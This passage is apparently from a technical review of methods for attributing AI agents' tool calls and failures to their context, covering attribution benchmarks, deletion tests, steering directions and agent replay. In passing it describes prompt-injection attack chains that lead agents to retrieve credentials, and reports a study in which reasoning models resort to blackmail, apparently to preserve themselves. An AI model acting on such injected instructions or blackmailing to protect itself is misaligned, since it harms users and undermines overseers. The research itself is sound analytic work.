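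| Behaviour | Trajectories scored | Incremental, Hit@1 | Incremental, MRR | Leave-one-out, Hit@1 | Leave-one-out, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task action | 409 | 0.621 | 0.802 | 0.372 | 0.652 |
| Harmful action | 531 | 0.341 | 0.558 | 0.541 | 0.698 |
| Refusal | 409 | 0.154 | 0.505 | 0.697 | 0.793 |
| All | 1,349 | 0.369 | 0.616 | 0.537 | 0.713 |

Leave-one-out does better overall, but incremental attribution does much better on task actions. Task actions are the easiest to attribute only with incremental attribution, and they are the hardest with leave-one-out. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that task actions are consistently the easiest.

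From these figures, the methods ranked different pieces of context first in at least 430 of the 1,351 trajectories, or 32%. Leave-one-out ranked the annotated cause first for 285 refusals and incremental attribution for 63, so they disagreed on at least 222 refusals. The same subtraction gives at least 102 task actions and 106 harmful ones. The true total is probably higher, because the methods can also make different errors on the same trajectory.

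### The distance between cause and action

Chen and colleagues also group the results by distance. A distance of 1 means the annotated cause comes immediately before the behaviour. The table gives Hit@1, and its last two rows combine the three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Distance | Trajectories | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task action | 1 | 117 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | 2 or more | 292 | 0.469 | 0.120 |
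| Harmful action | 1 | 189 | 0.413 | 0.852 |
| | 2 or more | 342 | 0.301 | 0.368 |
| Refusal | 1 | 205 | 0.180 | 0.946 |
| | 2 or more | 204 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
| All | 1 | 511 | 0.454 | 0.924 |
| | 2 or more | 838 | 0.317 | 0.301 |

Leave-one-out is more accurate overall than incremental attribution only because it does better when the cause comes right before the behaviour. When the cause is further back, the two methods are about equally accurate, and each finds the annotated cause less than a third of the time. The perfect scores for 117 task actions mean little, because typically only the system message and the user's instruction came before the action. Always choosing the last piece of context would score 0.379 overall, slightly higher than incremental attribution.

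In the refusals at distance 1, the annotated cause is the last piece of context. Both methods give it the same score, because each compares the full context with the context minus that piece. Chen and colleagues also divide the leave-one-out scores by the length of the output, but this doesn't change the ranking. The gap between 0.180 and 0.946 must therefore come from the scores of the other pieces. Incremental attribution usually gave some earlier piece a higher score. Its MRR for these cases is 0.554, which is only possible if the annotated cause came second in at least 70% of the misses.

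The piece that outranked the right source may well be one near the start. When the context is almost empty, nearly any text makes the recorded words more likely, because it establishes the language, topic and format. An opening message can therefore make the wording of a recorded refusal much more likely without making a refusal any more likely than compliance. This would also explain why incremental attribution almost never ranked the right source first with one of the A3Bench proxies. Scoring the difference in likelihood between a refusal and an alternative reply might remove much of this effect, but neither study tried it.

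Leave-one-out has the opposite difficulty with task actions at longer distances, where its Hit@1 is only 0.120. The annotated cause of these actions is probably the user's request in most cases. By the time the agent acts, its earlier tool calls and messages may have restated what the user wants, so deleting the request would change little. This redundancy is a plausible explanation, but Chen and colleagues don't test it. A recent tool result could also outrank the request because it supplies the details of the action. The MRR of 0.512 is consistent with either explanation, since it implies that the annotated cause ranked second in at least about two-thirds of the misses.

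### Chains of steps

Some harmful actions develop over several steps. For these, Chen and colleagues annotated chains of steps as well as a single cause. In one trajectory, a user builds up a pretext over several messages, then gives the instruction that leads the agent to retrieve credentials. The instruction is the annotated cause, the messages before it form the attack chain, and the tool use that follows forms the execution chain. The table shows the average share of a chain's steps that each method ranked in its top three.

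| Source | Chain | Trajectories | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attack | 30 | 0.000 | 0.233 |
| | Execution | 94 | 0.420 | 0.804 |
| Stage | Attack | 85 | 0.469 | 0.214 |
| | Execution | 70 | 0.261 | 0.635 |
| Canary | Attack | 12 | 0.625 | 0.292 |
| | Execution | 50 | 0.660 | 0.897 |

Leave-one-out finds far more of the execution steps in all three sources. These steps lie close to the harmful action and often contain the details it uses, so deleting one makes the action much less likely. This may also be why leave-one-out misses distant causes, since execution steps can outrank the instruction that started the plan.

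Incremental attribution finds more of the attack steps on Stage and Canary, but none on AgentDojo. Picking three steps at random from an AgentDojo trajectory of average length would find about a third of the attack steps, so finding none in 30 trajectories is unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues don't explain this result.

### How much the labels can settle

A language model helped write the labels for these trajectories. Software checked that each annotated cause came before the behaviour and that each chain was in order. A language model then reviewed the labels for meaning, and any that failed were annotated again. Chen and colleagues say people also reviewed the labels, and they accept that some trajectories may have other plausible explanations. They don't name the model that computed the likelihoods, so it may not be the model that acted as the agent.

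A miss therefore doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful. Suppose a user asks for a hotel, and the agent later writes "I will now book the Grand" before making the booking. The labeled cause would probably be the user's request. Leave-one-out might select the agent's sentence, which could be correct if we are measuring the direct effect on the last step. A hit is equally uncertain evidence, because the labels record what reviewers found plausible.

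The methods disagree whether or not the labels are right. If two methods rank different pieces of context first, at most one of them has found the most influential piece under any single definition of influence.

### Every method on the same refund

The refund example shows how far the methods can differ when the true behaviour is known. Together, the complaint (A) and at least one copy of the rule (B in the developer's instructions, C in the policy lookup) raise the refund's probability from 0.02 to 0.90. If the pieces arrive in the order A, B, C, the probability stays at 0.02 after A, rises to 0.90 after B and doesn't change after C, so incremental attribution gives B the full 0.88. If the order is A, C, B, it gives C the full 0.88 instead.

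The table sets these scores beside those of the other methods, all in units of probability.

| Method | A | B | C | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, or the gradient at the full context | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | The effect of a piece when everything else is present |
| Linear fit to all subsets | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.22 | The average effect over all combinations of the other pieces |
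| Shapley values, or integrated gradients from an empty context | 0.587 | 0.147 | 0.147 | The average effect over all orders of arrival |
| Owen values, with B and C as a group | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 | The same average, with the copies first treated as one piece |
| Drop and Hold | 0 | −0.88 | −0.88 | The piece alone, compared with everything except the piece |
| Incremental, order A, B, C | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | The rise when the piece arrives |
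| Incremental, order A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | The rise when the piece arrives |
| Incremental, order B, A, C | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | The rise when the piece arrives |

The developer's rule scores anywhere from −0.88 to 0.88, even though none of these differences comes from sampling noise, a proxy model or an arithmetic mistake. Its negative score under Drop and Hold doesn't mean the rule discouraged the refund. No piece is enough on its own to produce the refund, so Hold lowers all three scores by 0.88, which leaves the ranking the same as for leave-one-out.

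The incremental scores are Shapley values computed from one order instead of all six. In a real trajectory that order would probably be B, A, C, because the developer's instructions usually come first. Incremental attribution would then credit only the complaint, as leave-one-out does.

The copy of the rule that arrived first isn't necessarily the one the model used, because both copies are in its context when it writes the call. There is still a reasonable case for using the recorded order, since information can't affect an agent before it arrives, and a later copy may have made no difference if the agent was already committed to a refund.

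### When disagreement is informative

Studies outside agent research find similar disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME with a form of integrated gradients on language models. A model answered each multiple-choice question and wrote five explanations of its answer. The researchers then used each method to rank the explanations by how closely the words that influenced the explanation matched those that influenced the answer. Across 10,880 questions, the two methods put the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%.

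Two random rankings of five items would agree this often, although the paper calls it moderate agreement. The result concerns rankings of explanations, so the two methods may agree better about individual words. Noise in LIME's samples could also account for part of the disagreement. But when Admoni and colleagues trained models to write explanations that matched better according to one method, most of the improvement didn't carry over to the other, which suggests that the two methods measure substantially different things.

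Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreements often provide no information about the model. A method's scores depend on how it defines a missing feature, what it compares the input with, and which altered inputs it uses. Two methods that differ in these choices measure different quantities, so their scores need not agree. Sarpong and Commey recommend treating a disagreement as real only after checking that both methods explain the same output using the same pieces of the input, handle missing features the same way, and use enough samples to keep their own errors small.

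The comparison by Chen and colleagues meets most of these conditions. Both methods score the same behaviour, use the same pieces, omit removed text rather than replacing it, and involve no random sampling. They differ in which partial contexts they examine. Leave-one-out removes one piece from the full context, while incremental attribution uses only the beginnings of the trajectory. By Sarpong and Commey's principle, the disagreement comes from that choice, not from the model.

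This seems too strong. If the effects of A, B and C added up, every method in the refund table would rank them in the same order, and all except Drop and Hold would agree on their scores. The choice of partial contexts matters only because the pieces interact. When two methods remove text in the same way and still disagree, some pieces must depend on or substitute for each other in how the model responds to this context. The disagreement doesn't show which pieces are involved, but it is a good reason to try deleting groups of them.

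*GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, distinguishes disagreement caused by how methods divide up interactions from disagreement caused by how they fill in missing features. In one of its examples, a feature has a simple additive effect and takes part in no interaction, but is correlated with another feature. The first feature's score still changes depending on whether the replacement values take the other into account. Something similar could happen with text if one method deleted a sentence and another had a language model write a replacement to fit the context. Disagreement is therefore evidence of interaction only when the methods treat missing text in the same way.

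### An impossibility theorem for correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some disagreement is unavoidable when features are correlated. They consider rankings of features by overall importance across models retrained from different random seeds. A ranking is faithful if it matches a given model's importance scores, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (Completeness means something different in integrated gradients.) They show that no ranking of correlated features can have all three properties.

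It assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. In a credit model, these might be income and the ratio of debt to income. The proof is then short:

1. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, say income.
2. A stable ranking must do so for every retrained model.
3. Some retrained model relies more on the debt ratio, and a ranking faithful to that model must put the ratio higher. This contradicts the second step.

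Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. When two features are equally useful, retraining can reverse their order half the time.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a recorded tool call. Only one model made the call, and its weights are fixed, so a ranking of the context can be faithful and complete without holding for other models. Caraker and colleagues list the single-model case as an exception. The closest parallel is an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model. The old version might have relied more on the rule in the instructions and the new one more on the policy lookup, even if both issue the same refunds. No strict ranking of the two copies of the rule would then be right for both versions.

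For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores from at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. Retraining a large language model that many times isn't practical, but a method can still show ties for a single model, as Shapley values and the linear fit do for the two copies of the refund rule.

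## What deletion tests of faithfulness measure

Researchers also test attribution scores against the model's behaviour, because human labels can't show which of two disagreeing methods is faithful. They usually delete the pieces of context that a method ranked highest and check how quickly the model's original output becomes less likely. ContextCite uses a version of this test.

### How a deletion curve works

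The standard test has four steps:

1. Rank the pieces of context from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Record the probability of the original output with nothing deleted.
3. Delete the top piece, then the top two, and so on until nothing is left, recording the probability each time.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pieces deleted, and compute the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better because it means the output became unlikely after few deletions. Suppose the context in the refund example contains the complaint (A), the two copies of the rule (B and C), and a greeting (D) that has no effect. The table shows the refund's probability after each deletion.

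| Order of deletion | None deleted | One | Two | Three | All | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| D, B, C, A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| A, D, B, C | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The test rightly scores the first ranking better than the second. But the third ranking puts a meaningless greeting above both copies of the rule and still gets the best possible area. Once the complaint is deleted, the probability can't fall any further, so the order of the other pieces doesn't matter. Leave-one-out gives the greeting and both copies of the rule a score of zero, while Shapley values give the two copies a third of the credit between them, yet both methods get an area of 0.13.

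The reverse test, which starts with an empty context and adds the pieces in ranked order, would distinguish the first and third rankings. In this test, a larger area is better. The third ranking gets 0.35, while the first gets 0.57 because the refund becomes likely as soon as the second piece is added.

### Three recent tests

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* describes CAGE, a method for tracing influence through generated text. CAGE applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the answer back to the prompt. If a reasoning step has 0.6 of the influence on the answer, and a prompt sentence has 0.5 of the influence on that step, the prompt sentence receives a score of 0.3 through that step.

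The CAGE experiments used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were maths problems, questions that combine several facts, and requests to list some of the facts in a prompt. The deletion test replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and compared five attribution methods with and without CAGE. The methods did better with CAGE in all 120 comparisons, which covered every task and model and two versions of the area measure. The average improvement was 16% on maths and 11% on the other tasks.

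A second test inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of the maths problems and counted how many of the real sentences received roughly equal credit. The result was less uniform, with CAGE winning 17 of 20 comparisons. The two tests also ranked the underlying methods differently. On both Qwen models, integrated gradients without CAGE spread credit over the real sentences much better than leave-one-out did (0.38 against 0.19 on the smaller model, where 1 is perfect), but leave-one-out had the smaller deletion area (0.24 against 0.31). It isn't clear which test to trust. A model may not rely equally on every sentence of a problem, and the deletion score depends little on whatever comes after the probability collapses.

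*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer test that damages each token in proportion to its score. If a token scores 0.8, the test sets each number in its embedding to zero with probability 0.8. If the scores are good, this should change the model's prediction a lot, which is called comprehensiveness. A second run keeps each number with probability 0.8 and should change the prediction little, which is called sufficiency. The test measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, relative to the change from blanking the whole input. It divides each result by that of a random baseline, takes the logarithm, and adds the two logarithms. A total of zero is therefore no better than random, and because the scale is logarithmic, a total of 3 doesn't mean three times as faithful as 1.

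One of their datasets, LongRA, has passages for the model to complete. In one, a traveller lands in Japan and stays in "the capital", and the model should answer "Tokyo". An irrelevant sentence separates the two clues. Averaged over six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, LIME scored 0.48, SHAP 1.95, occlusion 3.01 and the new method, Noiser, 5.07. The SHAP variant here averages gradients at points between a baseline and the input, so its result isn't evidence about Shapley values computed by removing pieces. The published figures for the two Gemma models are identical for eight of the nine older methods, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out either model doesn't change the order of the four methods listed above.

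The gaps between methods depend heavily on the dataset. Occlusion's large advantage on LongRA disappeared on short factual statements, such as one about the sport LeBron James plays, where LIME scored 0.44, SHAP 0.48 and occlusion 0.46.

Another weakness of the formulas is that results can depend on how a method scales its scores as well as on which tokens it ranks highest. A method that gave every token a score of 1 would get full marks on both halves of the test, because the first run would blank every token and the second would keep them all.

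Tan and colleagues count how many tokens they have to mask before a model stops preferring a wrong token. They tested 60 failures by small Qwen models on instruction-following, maths, coding and agent tasks. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network and divides the output's score among the inputs at each layer. Two versions of it needed 1.7 and 2.0 masked tokens on average and removed the error every time. Plain gradients needed 3.7 and failed in two cases.

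This measure is easy to interpret because it shows roughly how much of a prompt someone would have to change. But masking can change a prediction without removing its cause, and there was no random ranking for comparison to show how often that happens. The test also counted a success whenever the model stopped predicting the wrong token, even if it didn't then predict the right one.

Tan and colleagues support their preferred method, relevance propagation, with an example in which a model used a comma despite an instruction to avoid commas. Relevance propagation highlighted "not allowed" and "commas", while gradients highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". They take this as a sign that relevance propagation is more faithful. However, the model broke the rule, so the rule may have had little influence on it, and a faithful method could reasonably give those words a low score.

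### When scoring and testing both delete text

A deletion test checks leave-one-out scores by deleting text, which is also how those scores were produced. If the test removes text in the same way, its first deletion repeats the leave-one-out measurement that found the largest drop. No other method can produce a larger drop at that step, but this isn't further evidence that the leave-one-out scores are faithful.

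The later points on the curve are less circular, because leave-one-out never measured the effect of several deletions together. Suppose a call has probability 0.90 when either of two copies of a rule is present and 0.02 otherwise, and the context also contains one irrelevant piece. Leave-one-out scores all three pieces zero. If ties break at random, its average area under the curve is 0.66. A linear fit to random deletions ranks both copies above the irrelevant piece and gets 0.46. The test correctly rates leave-one-out as worse, even though leave-one-out also works by deletion.

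The results for CAGE suggest how much the overlap matters in practice. One of the five underlying methods was a form of leave-one-out that replaced sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as the test did. Another, ReAGent, filled the gaps with words predicted by a separate language model. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, without CAGE, leave-one-out had the smaller area in eight, but by only 0.003 on average. Using the same filler as the test therefore gave it almost no advantage over ReAGent.

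Leave-one-out also beat integrated gradients in 10 of the 12 combinations. The test may favour methods that replace text, or gradients may be less faithful on these tasks. A deletion curve can't show which explanation is right. Comparing each method with and without CAGE avoids most of this problem, because both versions start from the same scores.

Noiser's lead over occlusion on LongRA may also be partly due to its resemblance to the test. Noiser finds the largest amount of random noise that leaves the prediction unchanged whichever token receives it, then adds that amount to one token at a time and records the fall in the prediction's probability. Adding noise is closer to the test's blanking of random parts of an embedding than deleting a whole token is. The lead comes almost entirely from comprehensiveness, the half of the test that damages high-scoring tokens, where Noiser averaged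 4.47 and occlusion 2.49. On sufficiency, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.51.

Someone could reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict the results of interventions. Under the interventionist definition of influence, a method that deletes a rule and measures the effect tests the rule's influence directly, so it seems odd to count this against the method.

This is a good reply when the test makes the same change an engineer is considering. If the engineer is considering deleting a rule from the developer's instructions, a leave-one-out score computed on the same model is close to what they need. But engineers often want to reword a rule, add an exception or change a tool's description, and the effects of deletion may not predict the effects of these changes. Most points on a deletion curve also come from contexts with many pieces missing, which nobody intends to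 give the agent.

### A direction inside the model that controls calling

Researchers can also change a model's internal computation while leaving its context unchanged. Gong and colleagues did this with their pairs of coding requests, in which "write" leads Qwen3-8B to call a tool and "discuss" leads it to reply in prose. At each layer, the model has a state for every token position, which is a list of numbers. They ran the "discuss" version of each request, but at layer 24 of 36 they replaced the state at the prompt's last position with the one from the "write" version. The model then began a tool call in all 200 held-out pairs.

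They also averaged the difference between the two states over 300 other pairs to get a single direction. Adding this direction to the state for an analysis request (such as one with "discuss") always produced a call, and subtracting it from the state for an execution request (such as one with "write") always prevented one. In a separate control test at the same layer, adding a random direction of equal size produced calls for 19% of analysis requests, and subtracting one prevented about 2% of calls.

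The direction also worked outside coding. After Gong and colleagues adjusted its size, it controlled every decision in 300 pairs of requests about web searches, databases and email. They also tested it in customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, with 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of context and at least 16 tools. Adding it produced a call at 70% of the points where the agent would have replied in text, but subtracting it stopped only 37% of Qwen3-8B's calls. In six other models, subtracting the corresponding direction stopped 61% to 97% of calls. Other parts of the computation therefore probably help sustain many of Qwen3-8B's calls in long contexts.

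To see where the direction comes from, Gong and colleagues split the computation in layers 20 to 23 into features, small components that each respond to particular kinds of text. The features more active for analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active for execution requests, mostly by making a call less likely. Switching off the five strongest of these analysis features, out of 655,360 features, made the model call a tool for 25.5% of the analysis requests it had otherwise answered in prose. The model therefore already tends to call a tool, and "discuss" suppresses that tendency while "write" mostly leaves it in place. The same imbalance appeared in all seven models, although the detailed analysis covers pairs of coding requests chosen because the verb changed the outcome.

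Behavioural evidence also suggests that models tend to call tools by default. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks that ranged from naming the capital of France to arithmetic with trillions. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B made 864. The models seem to have had the information to decide whether they needed a tool, because a simple classifier given their internal states from before they replied could predict which tasks they would fail without one, scoring 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. Sun and colleagues didn't look for suppressing features, so their results support the default but don't test Gong and colleagues' explanation of how a model overrides it.

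### Calls that depend on missing text

If a model tends to call a tool unless something discourages it, a call can depend on what the context lacks. Removal scores can't show this, because they measure only the effect of removing text that is present.

They can still credit the verb. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B called a tool for every request with an execution verb, but for only 32% of requests that had the task description and no verb. Deleting "write" would therefore often prevent the call, and the word would get a high score. But requests with neutral verbs such as "handle" or "process" usually led to a call too. The model mostly needed some verb that didn't signal analysis, and a high score for "write" doesn't show that.

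Removal scores can detect text that discourages a call. Analysis requests almost never led to a call when the tool's description was in the context, but their mean call probability rose to 0.41 when the description was removed. The description would therefore get a negative score for the decision to call, although an engineer might expect it to encourage calls. Replacing the description with neutral text of the same length gave a mean probability of 0.16, so its length or position seems to account for part of the effect. But some methods, including CAGE and gradients summed as absolute values, hide negative influence.

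Deletion-based methods can't score text that is missing from the context. Suppose someone accidentally deletes the sentence in a developer's instructions that requires a manager's approval for refunds over $100, and the agent then refunds $400. Leave-one-out may correctly show that the complaint and the remaining refund rule contributed to the call. But an investigator would most want to know about the deleted sentence, which leave-one-out can't test because it is no longer in the context.

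To find missing text that would have made the call less likely, an engineer has to insert a candidate sentence and rescore the recorded call. No list of candidates can be complete, but obvious sources include earlier versions of the instructions and similar trajectories in which the agent didn't make the call.

### Attribution scores checked against internal features

Gong and colleagues don't compute attribution scores, so their experiments don't show whether any attribution method would identify the influences they found. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares scores with internal interventions, but for the sentiment of film reviews rather than tool calls. The study used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that breaks down the model's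 state into thousands of features, few of which are active at once.

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from the features. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to score how much each feature contributed. For the causal test, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of it producing "wonderful" rather than "awful".

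For 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, depending on the classifier. The scores didn't reliably predict whether a feature made the model more positive or more negative. With the more complex classifier, the three methods agreed with each other much better, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right. But the scores explain the classifiers, while the interventions test GPT-2, so some of the mismatch may come from a classifier using information that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose a word.

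Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment to some sentences and deleted the only sentiment word from others, then checked whether the attribution scores for the edited sentence identified the features that had changed. SHAP scored 0.79 after insertions, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.52 after deletions, although GPT-2's word preference had shifted in the expected direction in 77% of those cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect.

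Gong and colleagues' pairs would allow a similar test for tool calls. The two requests in a pair differ only in the verb, so a method that explains why the model called a tool for one and not the other should rank the verb first. Researchers could also check whether the highest-scoring pieces move the state at layer 24 furthest along the direction that controls calling. Neither study includes such a test.

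## What running the agent again shows: Causal Agent Replay

Changing a model's internal state requires access to its weights, but anyone who can run an agent can change its context, let it continue, and see what it does. Rescoring a recorded call doesn't show what the agent would have done instead, or whether it would have reached the same result a few steps later.

Suppose the policy lookup holds the only copy of the refund rule. Deleting it lowers the probability of a refund at that step from 0.90 to 0.02, so rescoring gives the lookup 0.88. But without the policy, the agent may look it up again. If it does so 90% of the time and then issues the refund with probability 0.90, the customer gets the refund in about 83% of runs, and the lookup's effect on the outcome is only 0.07. Both figures are correct, but 0.88 measures the effect on one decision, not on whether the customer eventually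 gets the refund. Rescoring would also show the same drop whether the agent politely refused the refund or made a larger payment through another tool.

AttriGuard's replay stops after a single decision. Letting the agent continue can also reveal that deleted content has come back. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a test scenario where the models often resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. The researchers replaced one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model write the rest 100 times. At first, all types of sentence seemed about equally important, partly because the model often restated a removed idea later. When the researchers counted only runs in which the idea never returned, sentences that formed a plan seemed more important than other types. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, although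 a person reading the log would probably take them for the motive.

### Five ways to change a run

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, treats a run as a chain of steps. At each step the agent reads its context, chooses an action and receives a result. The user supplies a function that scores the final outcome from 0 to 1. The method can then intervene at any step in five ways:

- Draw the agent's action again from the same model and context.
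- Force a particular action.
- Replace a tool result.
- Edit the history that the agent reads.
- Switch to a different model from that step on.

The agent then makes all its later decisions again. The method repeats this many times and reports the share of runs with a bad outcome, with confidence intervals for that share and for the change from the recorded run.

Replacing a tool result or editing the history tests the effect of the text the agent read. Shah's attribution scores instead come from resampling the agent's actions, which tests whether a decision could have gone differently by chance. If a planted instruction makes the agent decide on a refund every time, resampling never changes the decision, so the step scores zero even though the instruction caused the refund. If the instruction worked only 60% of the time, the score would be 0.40. More reliable attacks therefore get lower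 scores. To find out which text was responsible, an engineer has to change the text, and still has to find any duplicates.

### The last step that could have changed the outcome

Resampling an early step also resamples every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides in its reasoning to refund it, calls issue_refund and writes to the customer. The refund was a mistake. The agent decides to refund 30% of the time, regardless of how it looked up the order. Once it has decided, it calls issue_refund 95% of the time.

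| Step drawn again | Share of reruns with a refund | Fall from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 0.285 | 0.715 |
| Decision | 0.285 | 0.715 |
| Call | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Message | 1.00 | 0 |

The lookup scores as high as the decision only because redrawing it leads to a new decision. Shah therefore picks the last step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero, since this was the last step where redrawing could have prevented the outcome.

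With 20 reruns per step, this rule usually picks the decision, which is correct. About one of the 20 reruns from the call ends without a refund, too few for the interval to exclude zero. With 200 reruns, about ten end without a refund, and the interval almost certainly excludes zero. The rule then picks the call, which mostly carries out the earlier decision, so the extra reruns make the answer worse. An engineer could avoid this by ignoring effects below a minimum size, such as 0.10, but the rule has no minimum.

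### Two synthetic tests

Shah checked the method on two small simulations with a known cause. In the first, the middle of three steps determined the outcome. The rule found that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect.

In the second, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. For cases like this, Causal Agent Replay computes Shapley values with the steps as players. To score a set of steps, it keeps their recorded actions, redraws the other steps, and estimates the probability of a bad outcome. The published total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The probability of a bad outcome is then 1 with both steps kept, 0.30 with one kept and 0.09 with neither. Each step's exact Shapley value is the average of 0.30 − 0.09 and 1 − 0.30, or 0.455.

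The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. The estimates added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. Redrawing one step at a time would give the earlier step 0.91 and the later one 0.70, which counts much of the effect twice.

These tests show that the calculations work when each step has a fixed, known probability of going wrong, but not how well the method finds causes in real agents, where nobody knows the right answer. Shah lists further limits. The demonstrations use mocked tools, which return prepared results and have no effect on the world. If a language model judges the outcomes, its errors add noise. The single-step scores measure a step's total effect, not its direct effect.

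### Replacing a step in CausalFlow

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a correction that would have saved a failed run. A language model proposes three corrected versions of each step, and CausalFlow tries each one and works out what would have followed. The step scores 1 if any version turns the failure into a success and 0 otherwise. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on maths, programming, web search and medical browsing.

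A successful repair shows that a better step could have rescued the run, but not that the original step caused the failure. If an agent had a 30% chance of succeeding just by trying again from that step, at least one of three uncorrected attempts would succeed 66% of the time. Comparing the corrections with unchanged reruns would control for this, but Bonagiri and colleagues compare CausalFlow only with a single-pass answer and with methods that have the model revise its answer.

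Most of the repairs also didn't involve real execution. Only the programming problems ran in full, with code and tests. For the other three sets, which supplied 354 of the 555 repairs, a language model predicted or graded the result. In a manual check of 51 clear cases from the two browsing sets, the grader was right about 91% of the time on one set and 86% on the other.

The model that wrote the corrections also saw the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of individual corrections fell by 21 percentage points on web search and 6 points on medical browsing, but rose by 6 points on programming. Some of the web-search corrections may therefore have worked by passing on the answer. CausalFlow still looks useful for debugging, where it helps to find any small change that works.

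### Why the same context can produce different calls

Reruns differ partly because a language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same context should always produce the same call.

In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. A model's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

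Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, software of this kind took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

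*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical differences hardly affect probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. They are therefore unlikely to change a function name that the model predicts with near certainty, but could easily change whether an agent calls a tool or replies when the two are about equally likely.

A small difference can grow over a long run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then phrased the next sentence differently. One run's first tool call searched a single file, and the other's searched a whole directory. Only the run that searched the directory completed the task.

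Arguments vary more between runs than the choice of function. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models 1,140 times at temperature 1, using simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same input. The average similarity between repeated runs was 0.87 for the sequence of function names and 0.69 for the arguments, where 1 means identical. The variation in arguments didn't predict whether a run succeeded, so an experimenter who requires an exact match will count many harmless differences as changes. Real tools add more variation, because a webpage or a database can change between runs even when the model's random seed is fixed (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

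### How many reruns are enough

Because of this variation, an engineer needs repeated runs with both the original context and the edited one. Rearranging a formula that Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, use to plan an experiment gives the number of runs for each version:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8 / d)²

Here d is the change in the call's probability that the engineer wants to detect, and p is the average of the two probabilities. The number 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d at the usual 5% significance level.

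| Change in the call's probability | Approximate runs per version |
|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.90 to 0.50 | 21 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 200 |
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 690 |
| 0.02 to 0.01 | 2,300 |

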